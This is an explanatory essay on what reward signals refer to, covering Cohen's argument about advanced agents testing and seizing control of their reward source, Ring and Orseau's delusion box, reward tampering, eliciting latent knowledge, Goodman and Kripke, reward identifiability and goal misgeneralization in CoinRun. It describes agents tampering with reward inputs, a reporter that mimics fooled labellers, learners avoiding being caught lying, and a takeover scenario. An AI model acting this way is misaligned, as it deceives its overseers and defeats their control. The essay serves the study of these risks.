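Suppose, using invented figures, that the agent starts out 90% confident in the distal hypothesis and 10% confident in the proximal one, which gives odds of 9 to 1. For a hundred days nothing comes between the box and the camera. Both hypotheses predict every reward equally well, so the odds stay at 9 to 1, and more days like these would not change them.

On day 101 the box shows 0.6 and the agent holds up a sheet that reads 1.0. A reward of 1.0 arrives. Allow for occasional faults by supposing that the distal hypothesis gave this result a probability of 0.01 and the proximal hypothesis gave it 0.99. Bayes' rule multiplies the old odds by the ratio of these probabilities:

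$$\frac{0.9}{0.1} \times \frac{0.01}{0.99} \approx 0.09$$

The agent's confidence in the distal hypothesis falls from 90% to about 8%. If it repeats the test and gets the same result, its confidence falls below 0.1%.

The agent would have to receive 0.6 while the camera was reading 1.0 to refute the proximal hypothesis. Because the reward is the camera's reading, this can happen only if the equipment malfunctions. Whatever numbers the agent chooses, and however often it repeats the test, every trial in which the box and the camera disagree will count against the hypothesis that the reward is the number on the box.

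The agent can also test the hypothesis that reward equals what the camera sees. Suppose it alters the recognition program so that the program reads 1.0 but passes on 0.3. The reward would be 0.3, which would refute the hypothesis. Cohen mentions the number sent down the wire as another candidate, and one of the interviewers extends the point to the agent's own memory. Each such test leaves a hypothesis that places reward closer to the learner, until the only one left is that reward is the number received.

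### From the source of a reward to its referent

The sheet of paper tests a hypothesis about where rewards come from, not about what the people who set up the box meant by them. If someone tapes a label reading 20°C over a thermometer, people conclude that they can no longer read the temperature from it, not that "temperature" means whatever is written on the label.

A reinforcement learner draws the other conclusion because its objective is the sum of its rewards, whatever produces them. Slides by de Font Reaulx contrast two designs. In the standard design, the agent learns from the reward signal and also aims to maximize it. In the alternative, a hidden parameter θ determines what is valuable, and reward signals are evidence about θ. For example, someone who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories, even before tasting it, because the information changes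 their estimate of its value. An agent with the alternative design could treat the sheet of paper as we treat the label on the thermometer, and ignore the rewards the paper produced.

However, the designer has to tell such an agent how rewards relate to θ, for example that they match the number on the box as long as the view is clear. Without that assumption, the agent might suppose that people value the sending of the reward itself. Cohen and colleagues make the stronger claim in their abstract that no observation can refute this hypothesis. In the cup case, an operator who wanted dishes in the sink would send the same rewards as an eccentric operator who simply enjoyed sending +1 after dishes went into the sink, so the robot could not tell them apart even if it never blocked anyone's view.

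One of the interviewers in Hear This Idea suggested correcting the agent during training. People could put paper in front of the camera themselves and press a button to indicate that the resulting reward does not count. Cohen replied that the proximal hypothesis could become "reward is what the camera sees, unless someone presses the button", which fits the corrections perfectly. But this makes the proximal hypothesis longer, while the distal one stays the same. Cohen thinks that with enough such exceptions, the proximal hypothesis might become so complicated that an agent that prefers simple hypotheses would never consider it, and he would like someone to investigate this. If it worked, the agent would adopt the right hypothesis because of its prior preference for simple ones, not because the corrections had refuted the alternative.

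These results are about discovery. They show that the evidence underdetermines what the reward indicates, not that the operator meant nothing definite.

### Six assumptions

The paper's conclusion about how agents will behave needs much more than the ambiguity. In the interview Cohen goes through six assumptions about advanced agents:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about an unfamiliar environment, including the origin of its reward, at least as well as a person would.
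2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it weighs the cost of gathering information against the benefit.
3. It does not start with a large bias in favour of the distal hypothesis over the proximal one.
4. Experiments that separate the two hypotheses are cheap.
5. If the agent has a rich enough range of actions, some course of action would probably give it control of the world.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent is likely to beat a weaker one in a game that it is possible to win.

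Assumptions 1 to 4 lead to the conclusion that the agent will run the experiment and, as a result, pursue the camera's reading. Adding assumptions 5 and 6 leads to the conclusion that this will end in disaster. An agent that wants the camera to read 1 forever can always use more energy to protect it from accidents, comets and people, and people need some of that energy to grow food. Someone can reject assumptions 5 and 6 and still accept the first four.

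Only assumptions 1 and 3 matter for the question of what a reward indicates. The agent must be able to think of the proximal hypothesis and must take it seriously. Assumptions 2 and 4 concern whether the agent will run a test, and without the test it would remain uncertain.

An example with invented figures shows how assumptions 2, 3 and 4 combine. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 0.6 per step for honest work and would receive 1.0 if it could control what the camera sees. By running a test, it loses at most one step's reward, 0.6. With 10% confidence in the proximal hypothesis, it expects to gain 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 on each later step, so the expected gain exceeds the possible loss if more than 15 steps remain. An agent that cared about only the next five rewards would not run the test. Cohen accepts that assumption 4 fails for such short-sighted agents, and he has designed a cautious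 agent for which assumption 2 fails.

If the agent instead gave the proximal hypothesis one chance in a billion, it would need about 1.5 billion steps to justify the same test. Cohen thinks something like this is true of a program that has only played chess. "Reward comes from winning at chess" is a short hypothesis. The alternative has to include a planet, a computer that simulates a chessboard and a process that decides who has won, and moving pawns is a poor way to investigate any of these. The household robot, by contrast, already has to model people, kitchens and switches to do its work, so including the button in a hypothesis adds very little complexity.

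### The delusion box

In an earlier thought experiment, Ring and Orseau ask what an agent would do if it were simply given control of its own inputs. Their paper, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, defines a delusion box as any mechanism that lets an agent directly modify what it receives from its environment. At each step, the agent sends an action to the environment and a small program to the box, which applies the program to the incoming observation before the agent receives it. At first, the program leaves observations unchanged.

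For an agent that maximises reward, the temptation is easy to calculate. Let p be the agent's probability that its environment contains such a box, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using it, where the maximum is 1. If it uses the box, it can expect more than p. If it does not, it can expect less than p·r̄ + (1 − p), even on the generous supposition that a world without a box would pay the maximum. So it will use the box at the latest when

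$$p > \frac{1}{2 - \bar{r}}$$

If the average reward is 0.6, the threshold is about 0.71. If an agent explores a world containing a delusion box, its confidence will eventually exceed that threshold.

Ring and Orseau compare this agent with three others. One has a goal instead of a reward, but it judges whether it has reached the goal from its observations, so it programs the box to show it observations that indicate success. Another tries to predict its observations, so it makes the box produce a sequence that is easy to predict. Both stop receiving accurate information about the world. The reward-maximiser changes only the reward and still receives accurate information about everything else, so it could know that the sink was empty and still collect the maximum reward.

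The fourth agent seeks knowledge, so it values observations that rule out as many accounts of its environment as possible. The output of its own program would rule out very few. Ring and Orseau conclude that only this agent avoids using the box constantly. They acknowledge that their arguments are less rigorous than proofs, but the comparison shows that replacing a reward with a goal does not help if the goal is defined over observations.

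### Reward tampering

The delusion box combines several kinds of interference that Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, separate. They distinguish the observed reward, which the agent receives, from the intended reward, which encourages the task the user has in mind. Both come from a function R of the state of the world S, but with different settings Θ:

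$$R_t = R(S_t; \Theta^R_t) \qquad\qquad R^*_t = R(S_t; \Theta^R_*)$$

The setting on the left is the one the computer is running at time t, and the agent may be able to change it. The setting on the right is the one the user intends, and the agent's actions do not affect it.

Their running example is an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. Its reward is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks. With one diamond and two rocks there, the reward is 1 − 2 = −1. If the agent edits the program so that rocks count in its favour, the observed reward for the same arrangement becomes 3, but the intended reward is still −1. This is reward function tampering, which also includes interfering with the feedback that trains the function. RF-input tampering corrupts the information that goes into the function without changing the function, as when an agent blocks a camera.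 In the kitchen example, writing +1 into memory is reward function tampering, and the photograph in the sink is RF-input tampering.

Everitt and colleagues analyse these cases with diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. An agent can have a reason to influence something as a means to reward only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's actions to the reward. The operator's belief, the button and the memory cell all lie on such a path, because the robot also affects the reward through them when it does its task as intended. The diagram shows that tampering with them could increase the reward, but whether it would depends on what the robot can do and how these links respond.

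This framework precisely defines the difference between doing the task and interfering with the report of it. But it takes the intended reward function as given and describes how an agent might depart from it. It doesn't explain what makes that function, rather than another, the one the user intended. That explanation would have to come from facts about the user.

### Does training make reward the goal?

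Cohen's argument concerns an agent that plans to increase its reward. The AI researcher Alex Turner argues that reinforcement learning will not usually produce such an agent, and his slogan is that reward is not the optimisation target. In his account, a reward changes the system by strengthening whatever processing led to it.

In the kitchen example, the argument is that the +1 strengthens the processing that occurs while the robot carries the cup, which is about cups, grip and the way to the sink. None of that processing is about the reward, so no tendency to seek reward grows stronger. Months later, the robot may learn that pressing the button changes its dispositions. By then it is disposed to put dishes in the sink, and pressing the button would gradually replace that disposition with one to press buttons. A robot that cared about dishes would therefore have a reason to leave the button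 alone.

Against the objection that training selects for systems that collect a lot of reward, Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If every +1 followed a dish in the sink, robots that aim at dishes would do as well as robots that aim at the +1. Similarly, evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet most people care about many other things.

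*Reward Function Design* uses addictive drugs to make a related point about learning systems that judge a plan with a learned value function (an estimate of future reward built up from experience) and consult the actual reward only after acting. Many people avoid a drug because they don't want to become addicted, although taking it would be intensely rewarding. Some people with an addiction take medicines that remove the pleasure, in effect editing the reward to agree with their values. The paper also warns that a learner can't distinguish a penalty for lying from a penalty for being caught lying, and expects the learner to end up avoiding being caught. The distal candidate (lying) and the proximal one (being caught) already differ during training, because some lies succeed.

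Cohen gives two answers to Turner in Hear This Idea. One is that a system is unlikely to get far more reward than any human could unless it is trying to. The other describes an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another. The agent starts each game without knowing what counts as success, so it has to treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence about what to do. It can also interfere with whatever it uses as evidence. Cohen suggests avoiding the word "reward", since the argument requires only an observation that serves as evidence about the goal.

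The answer works well for agents that must discover their task as they go. It has less force for a robot that has finished training and no longer receives rewards, since it has no signal to interpret. Cohen says that describing a chess program as believing that reward comes from winning means the same thing as saying that it just wants to win. The two sides still disagree about how often training leaves a system with such a strong leaning towards the task.

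Turner restricted his argument to methods that adjust behaviour directly, without learning a model of the world to plan with, and others have objected that the most capable systems will plan. He has since conceded that a language model may already have thoughts about reward from the text it was trained on, in which case reinforcement learning could strengthen them from the start. How often this happens is an empirical question. Observing a system study how its scorer works would be evidence about what the system pursues, but not about what its scores refer to.

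If Turner is right about the kitchen robot, button presses alone lead it to pursue dishes. Pointing would then have worked, at least in determining what the robot pursues. But the presses would not necessarily have referred to dishes, because on Turner's account a reward can strengthen behaviour without referring to anything.

### Computing the objective from a model

Instead of relying on training, a designer could change what the objective refers to. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, illustrates this with his dogs. He can't see them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. He cares about the dogs as his mental model represents them, and a pleasant illusion would make that model less accurate, so he has a reason to avoid such illusions.

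Hibbard's agent likewise first infers a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then calculates how good things are from the state of that model, including parts of the world it cannot currently observe. Putting paper in front of a camera would not improve the agent's score, because its model would include the paper. Hibbard supports the proposal with worked examples but does not prove that it works for a general class of agents.

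The designer has to write the objective before the agent has learned its model, so nobody can yet say which part of the model stands for dogs or dishes. Hibbard proposes giving the agent specifications to match against the model later. These could be text, images, sounds, tables of numbers or almost anything else. For example, the designer might specify a person by a name and address, a physical description and photographs. If nothing in the model matches, the agent fails or keeps looking.

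Hibbard's method deals with an agent that would rather alter the reward signal than the world, but the designer must first indicate the right thing in the world. One suggested way is to give examples, but this is also a form of pointing, and a photograph of a dirty cup could indicate the cup, dishes, dirt, or photographs of cups.

### What happened, or what the labeller would believe

People who label examples face the distal–proximal problem too. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), a report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes in camera footage and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the cameras will show afterwards. A thief might take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The predicted footage would then show a diamond, even though the predictor may well represent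 the theft internally, since that would help it predict what happens next.

To get at this knowledge, the designers train a second part, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?". People supply the correct answers for cases where they are confident. At least two kinds of reporter would do well in training. A direct translator reports whether the predictor represents the diamond as being in the vault. A human simulator reports what a person watching the footage would believe. The two agree whenever that person would be right, but they disagree about the thief's picture, which is the sort of case people wanted a reporter for.

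The labels can count against the direct translator, but hardly ever against the human simulator. Suppose, with invented figures, that people label 1,000 cases and a trick deceives them in three. The translator's answers differ from the labels in those three cases, so it scores 997, while the simulator reproduces the mistakes and scores 1,000. A mistaken label therefore has the same effect as the sheet of paper in front of the camera. Both make the report differ from what happened, and the learner's score depends on the report.

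More careful labelling reduces mistakes, but a reporter could still simulate the more careful labeller. Christiano, Cotra and Xu also consider preferring simpler reporters, much as Cohen hoped that simplicity might favour the distal hypothesis. Here, though, simplicity could favour the simulator, because a translator has to connect human concepts with the predictor's. This translation may become more complicated as the predictor models the world less like we do, while a model of what a human would believe need not. Christiano, Cotra and Xu's method is to propose a training strategy and then look for any plausible situation in which it would produce the simulator. Such a counterexample shows that the strategy is not guaranteed to work, but it is little evidence of how often the strategy would fail in practice.

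As with the photographs of wolves in snow, it is clear what the words refer to. "Is the diamond in the vault?" is an ordinary English question about a diamond, but training can still produce a reporter that answers a different question.

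## Examples that fit more than one rule

In the vault example, the direct translator and the human simulator agree on nearly every case that people can label. Adding more examples, and more varied ones, often helps, but how much depends on which rules the learner considers and which cases the teacher can show it.

### Counting the rules

Suppose the household robot describes each event by ten yes-or-no features. Before the first button press, it carries a cup to the sink, and this event has all ten features: the object is a dish, is dirty, is in the sink, is made of china, is a cup, is white and came from the table, and the robot moved it gently, in the morning, while the operator watched.

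A conjunction is a rule that requires one or more of these ten features together, such as "a dirty dish". Each feature is either part of the rule or not, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. One of them requires nothing, and the other 1,023 are conjunctions that all fit the event.

The operator then presses the button for a dirty blue china plate, which the robot carried gently from the counter in the evening. The plate shares six features with the cup, so only 2⁶ − 1 = 63 conjunctions still fit. The table continues the example, assuming that the operator watches every time and that no press means the event breaks the rule.

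| Event | Press? | Conjunctions left |
|---|---|---|
| Dirty white china cup goes into the sink | Yes | 1,023 |
| Dirty blue china plate goes into the sink | Yes | 63 |
| Dirty wooden bowl goes into the sink, carried roughly | Yes | 15 |
| Clean bowl goes into the sink | No | 8 |
| Dirty sock goes into the sink | No | 4 |
| Dirty bowl ends up on the counter | No | 2 |

After six events, the two remaining rules are "a dirty dish in the sink" and "a dirty dish in the sink while the operator watches". More events of this sort cannot distinguish them, because the operator rewards only what they see. If the robot does the job alone, it gets no reward, and a robot that treats a missing reward as disapproval will count this against the intended rule. The same problem arises whenever two features occur together in every available example. In a house where all the dishes are china, no example could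 distinguish "dish" from "china dish".

A learner that considers only conjunctions has already excluded most of the rules that fit its examples. Ten yes-or-no features allow 1,024 kinds of event, and an unrestricted rule can assign yes or no to each, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules. Each example of a new kind eliminates half of the remaining rules, but those left are always evenly split between yes and no on any kind the learner has not seen, even when only one such kind is left. Examples therefore give a learner evidence about an unseen kind only if it favours some rules over others from the start.

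### Grue

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman raised this problem for ordinary predictions. He defined a thing as "grue" if it is examined before a certain date and is green, or is not examined before that date and is blue. If the date is 1 January 2030, every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, but they predict different colours for an emerald first dug up in 2031.

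Nobody expects that emerald to be blue. Goodman asked what justifies people in extending "green" to future cases and not "grue", and he called this the new riddle of induction.

Which word looks complicated depends on which words the speaker starts with. Goodman used this point to answer the objection that "grue" is suspicious because its definition mentions a date. He introduced "bleen", which applies to things that are blue if examined before 2030 and green otherwise. Someone who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green", as grue if examined before 2030 and bleen otherwise.

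Goodman's own answer was that "green" is entrenched, meaning people have often used it in successful predictions. This describes human practice well, but a robot with no history of predictions has no entrenched terms to rely on. Other philosophers hold that green things really resemble one another and grue things do not.

Frank Jackson proposed a different answer in 1975. The emeralds in the sample are grue only because someone examined them, since they would still have been green if nobody had. Jackson argued that we should not extend a property to unexamined cases if the sample has it only because it was examined. To apply this condition, we need to know that the sampled emeralds would have been green if unexamined, which a determined defender of "grue" will dispute.

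Jackson's condition would also help the robot discard one of its two remaining rules. If the operator had not been watching, the dishes would still have been in the sink, but they would not have been "in the sink while the operator watches". This result is right for an operator who wants the washing-up done but wrong for one who wants the robot to work only under supervision, and both operators might have pressed the button on exactly the same occasions.

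### Quus

Saul Kripke posed a related puzzle in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose a person has never added numbers as large as 57, and now works out that 68 + 57 = 125. A sceptic claims that the answer should be 5, because the person has always used "+" for a different function, called quus:

$$x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

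Every sum the person has done fits quus as well as addition. The sceptic accepts that 68 plus 57 is 125 and asks what fact about the person makes it true that they meant addition by "+".

Goodman assumes we know what "green" and "grue" mean, and asks which of them we are justified in extending to new cases. Kripke asks which fact makes one rule the one a person meant. Suppose the operator's presses all fit both "dirty dishes in the sink" and "dirty dishes in the sink until 2030, clean ones after that". Goodman's problem is how the robot can justify a prediction about 2031. Kripke's sceptic argues that no fact about the operator so far makes either rule the one they meant, so there may be nothing for the robot to get right. That is a claim of indeterminacy, whereas Goodman's problem can arise even if the evidence merely underdetermines the rule.

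One reply is that the person was disposed to answer 125 if asked, so they meant plus. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, answer that this only moves the question, since one can still ask how anybody knows the disposition is for plus and not for quus. That objection is about knowledge, and there could still be a fact about what the person would have said even if nobody could know it. Kripke's objection from mistakes is stronger. Someone who regularly forgets to carry the one is disposed to give wrong answers, and if dispositions fixed what they meant, those answers would be right by definition.

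Another reply is that plus is the simpler rule. Kripke answered that simplicity can help us choose between hypotheses about what someone meant, but it cannot make one of them true. Simplicity therefore helps more with Goodman's problem than with Kripke's.

Kripke himself gave up the search for such a fact. On his account, we say that someone means plus when their answers agree with ours often enough, and we correct them when their answers differ. Barman and colleagues point out that a speaker's community keeps correcting them, whereas researchers test a language model against a benchmark, which is a fixed record of past judgements.

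One study uses addition to test whether correct answers on familiar cases show that a model has learned the rule. Models trained on numbers up to a certain length were almost always right within that length, but their accuracy collapsed beyond it. Six existing methods for improving performance on longer numbers often extended the range, but accuracy still collapsed past the new limit.

In another test, Barman and colleagues gave language models an explicit procedure for adding two numbers digit by digit and asked for every intermediate step. Qwen3-32B, an open model released in 2025, got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right but carried out the procedure correctly in only 24 of those 90. It got 39% of 35-digit sums right. People also make mistakes in long sums, so a wrong answer does not show that a model was following a different rule. But the five-digit results show that a correct answer is weak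 evidence about how a model reached it.

### A causal answer to Kripke's sceptic

Colin McGinn suggested in 1984 that causal history supplies the missing fact, a possibility Kripke did not consider. A person's use of "tiger" goes back through a causal chain to tigers, and the chain contains no aardvarks, so the word doesn't refer to aardvarks.

Martin Kusch objected in 2006 that the qua problem defeats this reply. He imagined a sceptic who claims that the name "Kripke" refers to Kripnam, who is Saul Kripke until 2006 and Hilary Putnam afterwards. McGinn could answer that Putnam had no part in the naming of Kripke. But on the hybrid theory, the person who introduces the name must think of its bearer under some description, such as "individual". The sceptic can then ask why "individual" did not mean "quindividual", a word for things that are one person before 2006 and another person later.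 Dropping the description would avoid this question but bring back the qua problem.

Douglas (2018) defends the hybrid theory in *The Qua-Problem and Meaning Scepticism* by borrowing from Kripke's own response to the sceptic. Even someone who doubts that words have meanings must admit that other speakers accept some uses of a word and reject others. Douglas argues that what they accept depends on the word's causal history. If Sam's parents had named him Bob, people today would accept "Bob" and not "Sam" as his name. Douglas applies the same point to the words in the dubber's mind. Speakers would not accept "individual" for something that changes from Kripke into Putnam, so the causal history of "individual" rules out the sceptic's interpretation. He extends this to "+", even though numbers cause nothing, by tracing the causal chain back to its first uses.

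Before 2006 nobody had occasion to accept or reject the change from Kripke to Putnam, so all the uses that speakers had actually accepted fitted "individual" and "quindividual" equally well. Douglas therefore has to rely on what speakers would have accepted, which is again a fact about their dispositions. A community's dispositions are a better candidate than one person's because others can correct a person's mistakes, but a whole community can also be wrong. Douglas claims only that the qua problem does not by itself rule out a causal answer to the sceptic, and his argument makes that plausible.

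The defence also relies on a community of speakers. An operator who works alone has no one to accept or reject a press of the reward button. A family that shared the button and argued about when to press it would come closer to the kind of practice Douglas describes.

### Rewards that produce the same behaviour

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in 2000 that inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, never has a unique answer. For example, a reward of zero for everything makes any behaviour optimal, so it fits whatever the person does.

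*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes how much ambiguity a source of data leaves about the true reward function R*. It treats the source as a function f that maps R* to the data the learner sees, such as demonstrations or answers about which of two courses of behaviour is better. Even with unlimited data, the learner can narrow its candidates no further than the reward functions R′ for which f(R′) = f(R*), so R* is only partially identifiable.

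Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Let g be what the learner wants to compute from the reward function, such as the best policy for a robot. The data are sufficient if

$$f(R') = f(R^*) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R') = g(R^*)$$

so that every candidate the data leave open gives the same result.

A standard example of harmless ambiguity is potential shaping. The designer assigns a number Φ(s) to each state s, with zero for states that end the task, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ as follows:

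$$R_2(s,a,s') = R_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Suppose R₁ gives nothing for picking up the cup and 1 for putting it in the sink. Let γ be 0.9, and let Φ be 5 when the cup is in the robot's hand and 0 otherwise. R₂ then gives 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 for picking up the cup and 1 + 0 − 5 = −4 for putting it in the sink. The totals are equal, because the second reward counts for 0.9 of its value:

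$$0 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9 \qquad\qquad 4.5 + 0.9 \times (-4) = 0.9$$

Under R₂, picking up the cup and putting it back on the table earns a total of 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0, so the robot gains nothing by repeating this. The same behaviour is optimal under both reward functions in every environment. A robot that learned R₂ would do the housework correctly, but someone who read its reward function might conclude that the owner disliked having cups in the sink.

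Other ambiguities are harmless only until the environment changes. Suppose a cup dropped into the sink lands upright half the time and on its side half the time. A reward of 1 for either result has the same average as a reward of 2 for upright and 0 for on its side, so the two reward functions produce the same behaviour in this sink. If the owner buys a sink in which cups always fall over, the first function still gives 1 for dropping the cup, but the second gives 0. Skalse and colleagues call this kind of change to the reward function S′-redistribution. It also allows any reward for events that cannot happen in the current environment, so watching the person there doesn't show how they value those events.

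A different kind of data can settle the question about the sink. If the owner compares a clip of an upright cup with a clip of a fallen one, indifference supports the first reward function and a preference for the upright cup supports the second. Combining demonstrations with comparisons, or observing the same person in several tasks, can remove ambiguity that would remain with any amount of one kind of data.

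### A planner and its opposite

Those results rely on the assumption that the learner knows how the person turns a reward function into behaviour, for example by choosing the best option. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Real people forget things, plan badly and give in to temptation, so a learner has to infer how they plan as well as what they want.

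Armstrong and Mindermann represent a person by a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a planner, which takes a reward function and produces a policy. The learner observes the policy π = p(R) and has to work back to the pair. Suppose a person always puts a dirty cup in the sink and never in the cupboard. At least three pairs fit:

| How the person chooses | Reward for sink | Reward for cupboard | Choice |
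|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the option with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Sink |
| Takes the option with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Sink |
| Ignores reward and uses the sink | 0 | 0 | Sink |

The second row reverses both parts of the first. If −p is the planner that treats each reward function the way p treats its negative, then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R. This construction works for any person and any behaviour. Any policy can also be paired with any reward function, because there is a planner that produces that policy whatever the reward is.

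A robot that inferred the first pair would put more dishes in the sink, one that inferred the second would keep them out, and one that inferred the third would have no reason to do either. Further observation would not show which pair is correct, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation.

A preference for simple explanations doesn't exclude all the strange pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Running p on R gives the policy, so a program for any pair that fits can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. A program for the pair that ignores reward needs only the policy and a short instruction to follow it whatever the reward, so its length is close to the minimum.

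A realistic pair probably needs a longer program, because it has to record people's values and biases separately. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they were willing to pay for goods. A realistic planner would have to include this effect, and the fact that it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann offer the claim about length as a conjecture, since nobody has written down a realistic pair. The result about the reversed pair doesn't depend on this conjecture. Adding two minus signs hardly lengthens a program, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish a person's reward function from its opposite.

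### What restores identification

People infer one another's wants every day and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that these don't come from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions.

In the formula that Jeon and colleagues use for feedback, the probability of a choice depends on β multiplied by the reward. Reversing the signs of both leaves every probability the same, so the data cannot rule out a person who reliably chooses what they like least. The usual assumption that β is positive rules this person out. It is weak and almost certainly true, but the designer has to supply it.

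Another approach is to examine the person's reasoning. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a hand he can beat only with four tens, but he has been betting confidently. Alice calls. She may want Bob's money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to please Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he will. Both motives lead to the same action, but through different reasoning. If we could read Alice's thinking as a computer program, we could check whether it used the cards or Bob's behaviour.

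This suggests that there can be a fact about what Alice wants even when one action doesn't determine what it is. But to read the program, we would have to know that the variable labelled "cards" represents the cards, which is a question about reference.

If we can assume that someone plans well, we can learn more about their preferences by changing their situation. For example, a person who would have to walk past a cupboard to reach the sink reveals more than one who has only a sink. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed in 2016 that observing an optimal planner in a wide enough range of environments determines its rewards, except for changes such as doubling every reward, which don't affect what the planner does. With planners as unrestricted as Armstrong and Mindermann's, no range of environments is enough.

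### CoinRun

In most reinforcement learning, the designer writes the reward into the program, so there is no need to infer anyone's reward function. In 2021, researchers showed that there is still a choice between rules that fit the same examples.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, so getting the coin and going to the right-hand end earned the same reward. After training, the researchers put the coin in random places.

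The trained agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than the reward it was trained on.

An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it by accident, so the researchers also measured how often the agent would have hit an invisible coin. The trained agent got the coin slightly more often than this. *CoinRun* (2023), a later study named after the game, shows why the comparison matters. It reports that an agent trained in the standard way got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, so the first figure alone would overstate the trained agent's success.

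When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin much more often in the tests, and moving it in more levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level learned to find coins anywhere.

The agent's behaviour also fitted more than one wrong rule. It might have been running towards the wall at the end or simply running right. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, as it would if it were simply running right. But a separate part of the system, which estimates how much reward to expect in each situation, gave its highest values just before the wall. The same training had produced two components that favoured different wrong rules.

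In CoinRun, the program rewarded the agent for reaching the coin, so the mistake was in what the agent pursued. Another experiment is less clear-cut. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. They call this misgeneralization *if* the agent was meant to collect lines. The program had rewarded only reaching yellow lines, so the rewards alone did not determine which choice was right.

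### Research on goal misgeneralization in 2025 and 2026

The effect of moving a few coins raises the question of how many such cases are enough. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call a training level "distinguishing" if the agent can lose reward by pursuing the wrong goal in it. For a mouse that should look for cheese but could learn to run to the corner, these are mostly the levels where the cheese is outside the corner.

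A theorem shows that the wrong goal can survive training if distinguishing levels are too rare. Suppose the total reward in each level lies between 0 and 1, and one level in a hundred is distinguishing. A mouse that always runs to the corner then loses at most 0.01 on average. Training rarely finds the best possible policy, and if it stops within 0.01 of the best score, it may produce this mouse. The theorem does not show how often this will happen.

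In experiments with three grid-world games, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of levels in two games and about 1% in the third. The 2% that made such a difference in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest deliberately looking for the informative levels. Regret is the difference between the best possible score in a level and the agent's score. A mouse that runs to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when the cheese is elsewhere. Their method keeps selecting high-regret levels for training, so the rare informative levels come up more often. In theory, a policy that comes close to minimising the worst regret cannot do badly under any mixture of the available levels.

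The practical versions worked better than ordinary training in most cases. With the cheese usually in the corner, all of them led to the right goal when only 1% of levels distinguished it from the wrong one. The most advanced version succeeded in all three games at every nonzero proportion of such levels tested, down to one in 100,000. But it used an exact calculation of the best possible score, which is seldom available. When it used an estimate of that score, it did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests.

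The method can't help if no distinguishing level is available. When the researchers removed these levels, the method worked only if the program could create new ones by editing the others. The method also requires a reward that is correct in the distinguishing levels. For the household robot, this means somebody has to reward it for putting a dirty dish in the sink when nobody was watching, which requires knowing that it doesn't matter whether anyone is watching.

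In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) investigate which rule an agent learns when several fit its training. They trained agents to reach a single object, such as a red cross, in an otherwise empty maze. "Red things", "crosses", "red crosses" and "any object" all fit this training. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, for 276 pairs of objects.

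The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent. Brown and Young scored each object for each agent, and the scores predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73% of the pairs left out of the calculation. Training had never required the agents to choose between two objects, but it had still given them fairly definite preferences.

Shape usually influenced these preferences more than colour did. Langosco and colleagues found the opposite with the yellow gem, so the feature an agent picks up seems to depend on details of the images and the training.

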